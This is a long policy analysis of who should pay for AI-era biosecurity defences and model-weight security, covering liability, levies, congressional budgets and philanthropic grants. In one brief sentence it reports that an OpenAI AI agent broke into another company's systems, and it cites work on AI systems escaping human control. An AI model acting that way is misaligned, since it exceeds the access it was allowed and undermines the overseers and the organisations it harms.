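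Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a dispute over whether companies should pay for any harm their AI agents cause (strict liability) or only when they failed to take reasonable precautions (negligence). A lab that has taken those precautions would still owe for any remaining harm under strict liability but not under negligence, so only strict liability gives it a financial reason to pay for surveillance as well.

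Even strict liability can't make a lab pay more than it has. Suppose a lab's model has a 1-in-1,000 chance this year of helping cause a pandemic costing $10 trillion, and the lab could pay $200 billion before going bankrupt. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the lab's expected payment is $200 million, or 2 percent of the expected harm.

A proposal in Lawfare would make the leading AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages that one of them can't cover. It is modelled on American state schemes in which other insurers help pay a failed insurer's claims. Each lab would then have a financial reason to care about its competitors' safety and to share the cost of an early-warning system. But a careful lab might have to pay for a disaster caused by a careless one, and the whole industry might still be unable to cover the damages from a severe pandemic.

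Compulsory insurance would replace an unlikely, enormous bill with a yearly premium, and insurers could charge careless labs more. According to AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), traditional insurance can't cover the most extreme AI risks, but catastrophe bonds could. Investors put up money in advance and earn high interest, but lose the money if a defined disaster happens. If a lab issued $1 billion of these bonds and paid investors an extra 8 percent a year for the risk, it would spend $80 million a year. AI Frontiers expects the bonds to push labs towards tougher safety standards. They would also provide money after a disaster, but the $80 million would go to investors rather than fund surveillance.

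A levy raises money before anything goes wrong. A levy of 0.15 percent on Anthropic's revenue, at its pace in the third quarter of 2026, would raise about $100 million a year, enough to buy the first stage of the early-warning system. Airline security is a precedent, as American passengers pay $5.60 per one-way trip for screening, about 2 percent of an average domestic fare, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The weakness of a flat levy is that a lab owes the same amount whether its safeguards are good or bad.

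It is also hard to estimate how much of the risk comes from AI. IFP describes a trial in which 153 biology novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory, some with access to AI models from mid-2025. The models didn't help substantially with the full set of tasks needed to make a virus, though novices who had them did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks. Models have improved a lot since then, and IFP's guide predicts that later trials will find they help more. A government could set a levy without knowing AI's exact share of the risk, but a court would need some evidence that a particular model had contributed to a particular disaster.

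The main objection to charging AI companies is that a government can reach only some of those who add to the risk. An attacker might use a stolen copy of a leading model, or a free model that a developer in another country has put online, and investigators might never learn which model was used. A developer who gives a model away earns little taxable income from it, and Axios points out that open models make it even harder to decide who should pay.

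If a stolen model caused losses, a court could at least make the original developer pay for them. But that would mainly lead developers to spend more on weight security. In the Gordon and Loeb example, a lab that had to cover everyone's losses from a theft, and had the money to do so, would spend almost four times as much on weight security. People who think weight security is futile against states would presumably prefer a levy.

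Open models reduce what the labs owe but don't eliminate it. If other developers' open models accounted for 40 percent of AI's half of the risk, the three labs' share of the early-warning system would fall from $50 million to $30 million, and someone else would have to pay the other $20 million.

### Governments, because everyone benefits

A government can tax everyone in its territory who benefits, so none of them can leave the others to pay. It also doesn't have to identify which AI model caused harm. IFP's *Catalyzing a Golden Age* (2025) uses the public-good argument to call for American government research funding. The money would go towards faster vaccine discovery before AI can help engineer biological weapons, and automated repair of critical software before AI hackers surpass human ones.

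Taxpayers might object that public funding for biosecurity subsidises AI companies. A company whose products made a pandemic more likely would keep its profits while the public paid for the defences. It would also have less reason to prevent an outbreak if it expected governments to stop every one. A levy on AI companies to help fund these defences would address much of this objection. Some public funding would be justified anyway, because natural diseases would threaten people even without AI.

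Governments also wait for one another to pay. If $150 million of the $1 billion benefit went to people in one rich country, its government would gain by buying the system alone, and the rest of the world would get $850 million of protection free. But if 50 countries each gained $20 million, none would buy it alone.

The funding of AI testing is similarly lopsided. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the British government has backed its AI Security Institute with £360 million, about $480 million, while the American equivalent will receive about $10 million this year. The British total may cover several years, but the gap would still be large. Security experts widely cited the institute's tests of Anthropic's Mythos model, and the results were just as useful to people whose governments hadn't paid for them.

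### Philanthropists, because they can move first

Foundations can pay for a defence before anyone has shown that it works, because they don't have to wait for a law or an election. In DNA screening, they have funded free tools for checking orders. They also helped start a consortium that has sorted more than 1.1 million DNA sequences by risk. Members' dues now cover part of the consortium's costs. IFP's guide to the DNA supply chain argues that free tools make it easier to win a legal requirement to screen orders, because they reduce the cost to industry.

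A small amount of money can matter a lot in a neglected field. IFP counts fewer than 50 people in the world who work full-time on DNA synthesis security. If each costs $200,000 a year, the total is under $10 million. The fivefold increase that IFP wants would raise it to about $50 million a year, which a single large foundation could afford.

It could not easily pay for masks for a whole country and keep replacing them as they expire. Philanthropic grants are usually much smaller. UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* describes a grant to study how well AI test scores predict what people can do in a real laboratory. The results could help a government decide what to buy, but the grant would cover only 3.4 percent of the cost of the early-warning system.

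Another drawback of relying on a few donors is that much of the evidence comes from people they fund. People who work at Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, wrote IFP's DNA guide, and Sentinel Bio also gave money for the main European study of what screening costs. The findings may still be right, but a government should get its own estimates before committing billions.

### The industries whose products could be misused

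Companies that make DNA to order are well placed to stop a biological attack, because they can check whether an order matches a dangerous germ and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. Hyperdimensional's *AI Biorisk* argues that controls on physical supplies are more practical than rules for AI models, because software is much harder to regulate. Screening also works the same way whichever model the attacker used, including a stolen or open one.

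It can make sense to give a duty to whoever can carry it out most cheaply, even if that means DNA companies, which could object that they didn't build the AI. Checking customers is also getting cheap. IFP cites a study in which a check cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with help from AI. A gene-length order typically costs $70 to $210, so for a customer who orders only once, the human check adds 7 to 20 percent and the AI-assisted check less than 2 percent.

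Screening DNA orders puts a company at a disadvantage if its competitors don't screen, even when the cost is small. The benefit goes almost entirely to other people, and if someone misused the DNA, investigators might be unable to trace it to the manufacturer. This helps explain why someone at a DNA company makes the unusual request, in The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, for national standards and real consequences for competitors that ignore them. Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) make a similar case for a legal requirement in *Competitive Compliance*. Nearly all the DNA providers and customers they interviewed said the biggest cost of screening was uncertainty about how much was enough, which clear rules would reduce.

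Partial screening may also achieve very little. Hovde and colleagues report an expert estimate that about 20 percent of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened, and an attacker who knows which companies don't screen can order from one of them. IFP describes a model in which an attacker picks a supplier, may be caught, and may try again. In that model, raising the share of companies that screen from 10 to 20 percent barely helped, but protection improved quickly above 50 to 60 percent. A company that starts screening while few others do therefore pays for it without making the world much safer.

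RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) found the same pattern in money.

| Policy for the EU | Average yearly benefit after costs |
|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | €193 million |
| A condition of EU research funding | €1.1 billion |
| A legal requirement for everyone | €4.6 billion |

RAND estimates that the legal requirement would prevent €6 of losses for every €1 it costs, which implies a cost of roughly €900 million a year. That cost includes both the checks and the value of research that screening delays or drives abroad. RAND may have overestimated the cost of the checks, because it assumed €100 for each flagged order, while some companies cite $20 per customer. The benefits are less certain because they depend on the chance of rare disasters. A British study estimated a lower ratio of £3.50 for every £1.

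If one country requires suppliers to screen orders, customers could turn to less careful suppliers elsewhere. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) note in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that many suppliers, particularly in poorer countries, have no legal duty to screen. But about 70 percent of suppliers of gene-length sequences are in the United States, China and the EU, so a few governments could cover most of the market.

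Current US screening rules are unclear. A 2024 framework required scientists with federal grants to buy only from companies that screen. An executive order in May 2025 called for a new version, which hadn't appeared by June 2026. Hovde and colleagues treat screening as still compulsory for sales to these scientists, while *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) concludes that the order cancelled the old requirement and left the future uncertain. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, a bill senators introduced in January, would require the Commerce Department to write binding rules.

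### Who pays now

Biosecurity measures differ in how much of the benefit goes to the person who buys them, and so in who already pays.

| Measure | Who mainly pays now | Figures from 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesis screening | DNA companies and their customers; foundations fund free tools | $1.18 to $14.04 to check a customer |
| Pathogen surveillance | Governments | £100 million for a British AI biosecurity lab; about $125 million a year for American sewage testing |
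| Protective equipment | Hospitals and employers for daily use, governments for stockpiles | About $980 million for the American emergency stockpile in 2025, which also holds drugs and vaccines |
| Indoor air disinfection | Owners of buildings | Hidden in the running costs of each building |

DNA companies probably pass most of the cost of screening on to their customers. Many of those customers are scientists with public grants, so taxpayers already pay for some of it. Because the cost per order is small, a legal requirement to screen seems better than a subsidy.

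Pathogen surveillance is the purest public good of the four, and the hardest to fund without taxes. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that the British government will pay for a non-profit laboratory to find new biological threats early and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The announcement didn't say what period the £100 million covers, so the annual amount is unknown. The government has also pledged money for a network of national biosecurity centres, according to its *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report*. Public funding can also shrink. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting America's sewage testing from about $125 million a year to about $25 million.

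A mask mostly protects its wearer and the people nearby, so hospitals have good reason to buy enough for an ordinary winter. They have much less reason to store ten times that number for a pandemic that may not come for decades, so a public stockpile makes sense for the rest.

Disinfecting indoor air with filters or ultraviolet lamps partly pays for itself. Suppose an employer can install lamps for $20,000 and expects to save $15,000 in sick leave, while the workers' families and other contacts gain $30,000. The employer won't buy the lamps without help, but a public subsidy of a little over $5,000 would make the purchase worthwhile and produce $45,000 of benefit. A levy on AI companies could fund such subsidies, but the employer would still pay most of the cost.

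### What AI companies and their foundations have given

The largest promises come from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns part of OpenAI. Zaremba writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation is finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience. It expects to invest more than $1 billion across all its programmes over the next year. It also expects to invest $25 billion in resilience and curing diseases, but gives no timetable for this.

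Only part of this money will pay for societal defence. The resilience programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. If the foundation split the $130 million evenly among these four areas, biosecurity would get about $33 million. Zaremba proposes strengthening protective equipment and indoor air cleaning, but gives no amounts for either.

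The foundation does use the public-good argument to choose some of its grants. In September 2026 it announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets that anyone can use. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, explain that some valuable datasets may never exist without such funding, because no single institution has enough incentive to pay for them. Most of the funded work is medical research, though some of it concerns how diseases spread.

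The companies themselves have mostly given access to their own products.

| Giver | Purpose | Announced value | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Cyberdefence for essential services | $1 billion | Subsidised AI tools, training and technical support |
| OpenAI | British AI biosecurity lab | £100 million | Computing and model credits |
| Anthropic | British AI biosecurity lab | Up to £100 million | Model credits, access and technical support |

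The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that the cyberdefence programme will start with American water utilities, electricity grids, local governments, community banks and non-profits. These are sensible recipients because many have old software and few security staff. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a similar scheme that gives approved developers and American government partners access to the company's biology model. Google DeepMind may also give the British lab access to its models, and the chip company Nvidia has pledged $250 million of computing power for British AI safety research.

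Credits for a good AI model can be very useful to someone looking for software flaws or designing a vaccine, but they are much less flexible than cash. A water company may use them to find a weakness in its systems but have no money for an engineer to fix it, and a health agency can't exchange them for masks.

The announced values may also overstate what the companies give up. If it costs a lab 40 pence to provide £1 worth of credits, £200 million of credits would cost £80 million. The cost is closer to the full £200 million if a chip shortage forces the lab to turn away paying customers. In that case the credits could also compete with alignment research, which needs the same chips.

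### Safety budget, marketing or endowment?

According to Granted AI, a website for people seeking grants, the foundation can give on such a scale because it kept a significant stake in OpenAI when the company restructured. Its grants therefore come from an endowment and don't directly reduce what OpenAI spends on alignment or weight security.

The companies haven't said which budgets their gifts come from. OpenAI's marketing budget is a plausible source for the $1 billion. OpenAI announced the gift on the same day as a new flagship model, less than two months after one of its AI agents broke into another company's systems, and while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. A water company that receives subsidised tools may also become a paying customer later. These are reasons to suspect a commercial motive, but a water company that fixes its software is safer whatever the motive.

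If the money did come from marketing, it probably took nothing from other safety work. If it came from a safety budget, it may have displaced some alignment or misuse work, but none of the companies has reported such a cut. The companies also have not linked their gifts to savings on weight security, so the gifts are not evidence that cutting security would pay for vaccines.

The foundation's wealth rises and falls with the value of OpenAI, so a theft of model weights that badly damaged OpenAI's business would also leave the foundation with less to spend on biosecurity.

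## Do governments face this tradeoff?

Governments pay for both weight security and societal defence. A finance minister who lost faith in weight security could in principle spend the money on vaccines instead, while a lab has little reason to do so. In the United States, though, Congress pays for the two through different bills, and money cut from one bill doesn't automatically go to another.

### What governments add to a lab's security

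Most public spending on weight security buys things a lab can't easily get elsewhere. Intelligence agencies warn companies about foreign hackers, as American agencies did over distillation in September 2026. Government bodies write security standards, and the draft SL5 standard builds on one of them. Governments also decide who gets a security clearance. Subsidies for secure data centres would cost far more, with Nevo suggesting tens of billions of dollars, but they are only a proposal.

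In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that labs could stop the best state hackers only with government help. Even Microsoft, with far more security staff than any AI start-up, regularly loses data to state hackers. Governments can vet employees intensively, threaten leakers with prison and guard a building like a military base. Aschenbrenner also wanted the National Security Agency to test the labs' defenses by repeatedly trying to break in. One security expert told him that China could probably still steal the weights after an all-out private effort, if theft were its top priority. The expert said only something close to a government project would bring the chance below 10 percent.

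That estimate is one unnamed person's guess, and governments have a poor record of protecting their own data. Aschenbrenner's list of successful state hacks includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the American government. Government help looks necessary for SL5, but it may not be enough.

Government spending on weight security can also serve other kinds of safety. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments strengthen the protection of weights as part of preparing for AI systems that escape human control. A government that cut this spending because it thought spies would get in anyway might also be less prepared for such an escape.

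### Twelve spending bills

Congress decides every year how much to spend on most agencies. This money is called discretionary spending, and it excludes programmes such as Social Security, which continue without a yearly vote. The appropriations committee in each chamber starts with a total and divides it among twelve subcommittees. Each subcommittee then writes a bill that divides its share among the agencies it covers. The two chambers have to agree on the final bills, which they often combine into one large package.

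Four different subcommittees fund the agencies that matter most here.

| Agency | What it does | Latest figure | Subcommittee | Neighbours in the same bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Intelligence and security advice | Secret; a leaked document showed a request of $10.8 billion for 2013 | Defense | Troops, ships, aircraft |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | AI testing and standards | $15 million | Commerce, Justice, Science | NASA, the FBI, science grants |
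| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Protection of civilian government networks and essential services | About $2.9 billion in fiscal 2025 | Homeland Security | Border control, airport screening, disaster relief |
| BARDA and CDC | BARDA: vaccines and drugs for emergencies; CDC: disease surveillance and control | About $1 billion and $9.2 billion in fiscal 2025 | Labor, Health and Human Services, Education | Medical research, schools, job training |

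CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was still called the AI Safety Institute when Brookings published *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025). IFP puts CAISI's funding at $15 million and estimates that it needs at least $84 million a year for the work the administration's AI Action Plan gives it. A newspaper report put this year's funding closer to $10 million, so the two sources may be counting different things.

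If the Commerce, Justice, Science subcommittee decided that AI security was hopeless and eliminated CAISI's $15 million, it would probably give the money to the FBI, NASA or another agency it funds. For the money to reach BARDA, the full committee would have to move $15 million from that subcommittee to the health subcommittee, which would then have to choose BARDA over cancer research and schools. The cut would not automatically lead to either step.

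In its fiscal 2026 budget, the White House proposed cutting about $491 million from CISA and $3.6 billion from the CDC, while asking for much more money for border enforcement. These were only proposals, but they show that cutting cyberdefence may do little to help fund disease control, or vice versa.

The agencies also combine weight security with societal defence. Most of CISA's work protects government networks, power grids and water systems, which is societal defence. CAISI works on security and also tests models for dangerous abilities. No public budget shows how much either agency spends on keeping weights secret, so a legislator who wanted to cut only that spending would struggle to identify it.

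Some biodefence is funded by the same spending bill as security. The Defense bill funds both the NSA and the Pentagon's programme against chemical and biological weapons. The Homeland Security bill has funded both CISA and BioWatch, a network of air samplers used to look for dangerous germs. A subcommittee could move money between the programmes in its bill without anyone else's permission, so the tradeoff is more plausible here, although spending on ships and border guards would compete for the same money.

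### What could connect the budgets

A legal limit on total spending makes even unrelated agencies compete for money. The Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 set separate limits for defence and non-defence discretionary spending in fiscal 2024 and 2025. The non-defence limit for 2025 was about $711 billion. Under such a limit, every extra dollar for CAISI has to come from another non-defence programme, such as BARDA or the CDC. The NSA's money counts as defence spending, so cutting it would not free up money for the CDC.

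Even then, a small increase in CAISI's budget would take little money from biodefence. Suppose Congress raised that budget by $69 million, to the level IFP recommends, and cut every non-defence programme by the same percentage to pay for it. The CDC would lose about $900,000 and BARDA about $100,000, together about 1.4 cents for every extra dollar CAISI received.

If, however, Congress took a $20 billion subsidy for secure data centres entirely from one year's non-defence spending, the same kind of across-the-board cut would cost the CDC about $260 million and BARDA about $29 million. Congress would probably spread the subsidy over several years and pay for some of it from the defence budget, but biodefence agencies would still have good reason to worry about a programme of that size.

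The White House can also propose moving money between agencies. Its Office of Management and Budget reviews every agency's request before the president sends a budget to Congress, so one official could propose a cut at CAISI and a matching increase at BARDA. Congress doesn't have to follow the proposal, and its subcommittees often don't. Still, an argument for moving money from weight security to biodefence would be most likely to succeed at this office, because someone there sees both requests at once.

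For governments, attention may be scarcer than money. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) proposes that the federal government prepare for AI threats using methods from counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning. The officials who know those methods already have other threats to plan for. A committee that spends the spring on a bill about stolen weights may not get to a bill about DNA screening before an election, even if neither costs much.

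Emergencies weaken this tradeoff. Congress can exempt emergency spending from budget limits, and after the Covid-19 pandemic began, it spent heavily on health without first finding cuts elsewhere. A serious theft of AI weights could prompt similar emergency spending. The tradeoff is therefore likely to be sharpest in years when neither problem is treated as an emergency.

### Britain's spending review

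Britain decides more of its budget at once. The AI Security Institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, while the UK Health Security Agency, which handles outbreaks, belongs to the Department of Health and Social Care. The National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, and is funded with the intelligence agencies. But the Treasury negotiates with all of these departments in a single spending review. The 2025 review set day-to-day budgets for the three years to spring 2029.

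During a spending review, the Treasury could move money from AI security to health security, and Parliament would almost certainly approve. Health security would still have to compete with hospitals for that money. Between reviews, each department mostly has to work within its existing budget, so a saving at the AI Security Institute would probably go to other science and technology programmes. The displacement rate could therefore be fairly high for a few months every few years and close to zero the rest of the time.

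### What foreign aid shows about moving money

There seems to be no estimate of the displacement rate for government spending on weight security, but economists have studied the same problem in foreign aid. If a donor pays for new schools, the recipient government may cut its own school budget by the same amount and spend the money on tanks. The aid has then, in effect, paid for tanks, even though the donor can visit the schools.

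Feyzioglu, Swaroop and Zhu (1998), in *A Panel Data Analysis of the Fungibility of Foreign Aid*, looked for such switches in 14 developing countries between 1971 and 1990. For each sector, such as energy, they estimated two things:

- β, the increase in the government's spending on the sector when it has one more dollar to spend on anything
- c, the increase when it receives one more dollar in cheap loans reserved for that sector

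If c is 1, the whole loan adds to the sector's spending. If c is no higher than β, reserving the money made no difference, because the government treated it like any other income. The fungible share, φ, measures where a sector falls between these extremes:

φ = (1 − c) / (1 − β)

| Sector | Extra spending per dollar of general money (β) | Extra spending per dollar of reserved loans (c) | Fungible share (φ) |
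|---|---|---|---|
| Transport and communication | $0.10 | $0.92 | 0.09 |
| Energy | $0.01 | $0.36 | 0.65 |
| Agriculture | $0.03 | −$0.05 | 1.08 |

Governments spent nearly all the transport loans on transport. They treated about two thirds of the energy loans, and all the agricultural loans, as general income. (The estimate for agriculture was 108%, which is impossible for a share but within the margin of error of 100%.) Feyzioglu and colleagues also concluded that governments diverted education loans, but this is less certain. A calculation based on public investment supported it, but one based on government spending was too imprecise to rule out either full diversion or none. Despite donors' fears, there was no sign that the money went to the military.

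Money from the transport loans may have stayed in transport because many of the loans required the government to pay part of the cost. Roads and ports are also large, indivisible projects, so a government has less room to cut its own contribution. An SL5 data centre is similar in both respects if a lab and a government share the cost. General funding for a lab's security team would be easier to divert to other uses.

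Even when money is fully fungible, little of it may reach a particular use. In these 14 countries, an extra dollar of general money raised health spending by only about 2 cents. If a government with the same habits saved $100 million on weight security and treated all of it as general income, health spending would rise by about $2 million. The pessimists' argument depends on the savings going to biodefence, which might not happen even if the government were free to spend all of them on anything.

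Each dollar of agricultural loans was associated with about 19 cents of extra health spending, but I wouldn't put much weight on this as evidence that diverted money sometimes reaches a particular cause. Each dollar of transport loans was also associated with 14 cents of extra health spending, and diversion can't easily explain that, because governments had spent almost all of those loans on transport.

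Later work found less diversion. Van de Sijpe (2013), in *Is Foreign Aid Fungible?*, separated aid that passes through a government's budget from aid that doesn't, such as technical cooperation, in which donors may pay foreign experts directly. A researcher who counts the experts' pay as aid but can't find it in the government's accounts may wrongly conclude that the government diverted the money. After allowing for this, Van de Sijpe found that technical cooperation displaced at most a little of governments' own spending on education and health. A researcher could easily make the same mistake with weight security, because free advice from the NSA would never appear in a lab's accounts.

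To apply these methods to the United States, a researcher would need many years in which spending on weight security rose or fell for reasons unrelated to biodefence. The spending is too new for that, and much of it is secret.

### What $10 billion would have to achieve

A government can also ask whether a programme is worth its cost, wherever the money comes from. RAND did this for a proposed $10 billion national research programme in *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security* (March 2026). According to a summary on the discussion site Society Speaks, RAND used break-even analysis to examine whether the investment could be justified under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs. In an October 2025 report, RAND similarly considered what would have to be true for the benefits of preventing, mitigating and responding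 to AI risks to justify the costs.

Break-even analysis avoids having to predict the chance of a catastrophe. It works out how much good a programme would have to do to pay for itself, and leaves the reader to judge whether that is plausible. In the simplest version,

break-even reduction in risk = cost of the programme ÷ loss from the disaster

The following figures illustrate the method for a $10 billion programme and are not RAND's results.

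| Loss from the disaster | Reduction in its probability needed to break even |
|---|---|
| $100 billion | 10 percentage points |
| $1 trillion | 1 percentage point |
| $10 trillion | 0.1 percentage points |

If a $10 trillion disaster had a 1 percent chance of happening, the programme would have to remove a tenth of the risk to pay for itself. If the chance were only 0.05 percent, the programme couldn't pay for itself through risk reduction alone, even if it removed the risk entirely. Other benefits, such as more reliable AI products, would reduce the amount of risk it had to remove.

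The $10 billion would be large compared with existing programmes. CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership* puts the government's non-defence spending on AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025. In 2021, a national commission had recommended that this spending reach $16 billion by fiscal 2025.

Government spending on AI safety is small compared with what some economists would justify. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million that American policymakers are willing to spend to save one life. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person. If the danger falls within the next two decades, spending 5 percent of GDP a year could be worthwhile, depending on how well the spending works. In most versions of Jones's fuller model, spending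 at least 1 percent of GDP, or about $300 billion a year for the United States, is justified even if future generations are given no weight.

Passing a break-even test doesn't settle which programme should come first. A $10 billion security programme that prevents $30 billion of expected losses passes easily. But if spending the same $10 billion on vaccines would prevent $60 billion of losses, a government that can afford only one should buy the vaccines. If Jones is roughly right, a government should fund both, and increasing the total budget would be much better than moving money between them.

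The value of one programme can also depend on the other. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) agrees with Toner that controls on dangerous AI only provide time to build defences, and adds that governments should use that time to control the other inputs an attacker needs. Weight security should also provide time, because it makes theft more expensive. If a country needs three years to build its defences, two extra years of secrecy could be very valuable, but only if someone has paid for the defences.

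### Making labs pay through regulation

Governments can require labs to improve weight security instead of paying for it themselves. In *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, argues that voluntary commitments are a start but real security needs enforceable standards and independent oversight. A rule that applied to all labs would also ease Brundage and Ladish's worry about competition, because a lab's competitors would have to accept the same slowdown.

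Checking that labs comply would cost little. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sorts independent audits of safety and security into four levels and gives very uncertain estimates of their cost. An audit would cost about $300,000 to $600,000 at the basic level and about $1 million or more at the next. The two highest levels would cost several million dollars a year, but the third looks very difficult today and the fourth infeasible. Even several million dollars is a small fraction of Anthropic's daily revenue. A lab would spend more on building what it needs to pass an audit than on the audit itself.

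The public still pays for the people who write and enforce the rules. If a regulator relied on CAISI for technical advice, CAISI would need to expand, which would bring back the competition with NASA and the FBI for funding, though for tens of millions of dollars instead of tens of billions. It is also hard to know which rules would work. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, surveyed 24 American experts because it was so uncertain how well the available measures would work.

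Regulation shifts the tradeoff from the government to the lab, where a badly written rule could make security compete with alignment. A regulator can reduce that danger by protecting both. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a lab that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. The regulator limits how much service customers lose and how long new abilities can be delayed. Computing power for extra safety research has to come from customers or capability research, and which loss is smaller depends on how much customers would gain if the lab reached the frontier sooner.

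In Gan's main case, moving computing power from customers to safety work early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from an assumed 75 percent to 51 percent, or from an assumed 25 percent to 14 percent. The best rule that also takes some computing power from capability research lowers it by at most one more percentage point. The numbers depend on the assumptions, and the model doesn't include weight security. But it shows that a regulator could support more safety work without taking anything from public budgets or other safety work, as long as customers accept slower or more expensive service.

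If a government wants more security than it can reasonably force labs to buy, it can subsidize security instead. ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation), an advocacy group that wants federal money for methods of checking AI systems, points out that federal medical research funding increased biotechnology patents without crowding out private investment. Security subsidies could crowd out private spending, because labs already buy some security for their own benefit. In the earlier example, a lab would spend $347 million out of self-interest. If the government gave it $100 million for guards and monitoring it was going to buy anyway, the lab could cut its own security spending by $100 million and rent more chips. The government could make this harder by paying only for measures beyond what the lab would buy on its own and requiring the lab to cover part of their cost.

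## Do philanthropic funders face this tradeoff?

A charitable foundation that stops funding weight security research can give the same money to alignment or biosecurity. It isn't racing to train a model, so it won't spend the savings on computing power, and it doesn't need Congress to move money between bills. If the foundation has fixed its total safety spending for the year, each dollar it spends on weight security leaves one dollar less for other safety work, which is a displacement rate of 1.

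Many funders can change how much they give in a given year, though. One with a large endowment can give $5 million more this year and $5 million less in 2032. The extra money still displaces some later spending, but nobody can say which spending that will be.

### How the main funders divide their money

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gives more to AI safety than any other foundation. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, lists 2026 estimates for about ten funders. These add up to roughly $1.8 billion, with some double counting, and Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the total.

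| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | Separate budgets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million for AI, $65 million for biosecurity | On track for over $1 billion for AI; over $150 million so far for biosecurity | Reports AI and biosecurity separately, but security and alignment together |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million for AI | About $350 million for AI (estimate) | Separate funds for separate causes |
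| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million for AI safety | About $20 million (estimate) | A programme for AI safety science |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million for all causes | $64 million for all causes in its main round | One competition for everything |

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder gave about five and a half times as much to AI as to biosecurity in both 2024 and 2025, while both totals more than doubled. This pattern is consistent with either two independent budgets or a single budget split in a fixed ratio. One person leads both programmes, so moving money between them should be fairly easy. The biosecurity team runs its own call for proposals, and its applicants don't compete directly with AI researchers. Weight security groups do, because the same AI portfolio funds both them and AI researchers.

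Longview mainly advises rich donors, who decide for themselves which causes to support. It also runs private funds, including one for AI and one for nuclear weapons policy. Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* announces that the fund, which let small donors support work on several risks at once, is closing. It had granted only about $3.5 million since 2022, so its closure has little effect on how money is divided overall. But a donor who gives to the AI fund has already chosen AI over biosecurity before any grantmaker compares the two.

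Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Wendy Schmidt and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, mostly supports academic research. It has also contributed to the AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and philanthropists jointly finance. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes more than $5 million in grants to 11 projects, chosen after calls for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content.

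The tradeoff is easiest to see at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and in 2026 also for Moskovitz. Its assessors state how valuable another dollar would be to each applicant, with the value falling as the applicant's grant grows. Tallinn similarly states how valuable it would be to give each assessor another dollar to allocate. A group that protects weights therefore competes for money with groups working on alignment, vaccines and longevity.

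In 2025 the fund also calculated who would get the money if its budget were larger. The results, in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), show how much the answer depends on the size of the increase:

| Recipient | Share of the first extra $5 million | Share of the next $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio (biosecurity) | 16% | 2% |
| METR (tests of AI models) | 4% | 10% |

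The fund weighted its assessors differently for the last $10 million, which may explain part of the change. Still, if a new weight security group had taken $500,000 of the first $5 million and the assessors had cut everyone else in proportion, SecureBio would have lost about $78,000, and groups working on AI would have lost most of the rest.

The total in these rounds isn't really fixed either. The fund expected to distribute $14 million to $28 million in its 2026 main round and ended up with $63.64 million. Some of the increase came from a second donor, and good applications may also have persuaded the donors to give more.

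### What charity pays for in weight security

Charities pay for research, standards and training that many labs can use. They don't pay for labs' guards or secure buildings, which most charities can't afford but the leading labs can.

Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* records a $6 million gift to RAND in August 2024, which RAND's chief executive allocated to that centre. The centre studies much more than weight security, so it would be wrong to count the whole gift as weight security spending.

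The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 grants are easier to classify.

| Recipient | Work | From Tallinn | From Moskovitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Level 5 | Preparing labs for SL5 | $34,000 | $405,000 |
| TamperSec | Hardware that protects weights and helps verify how AI is used | $274,000 | $324,000 |
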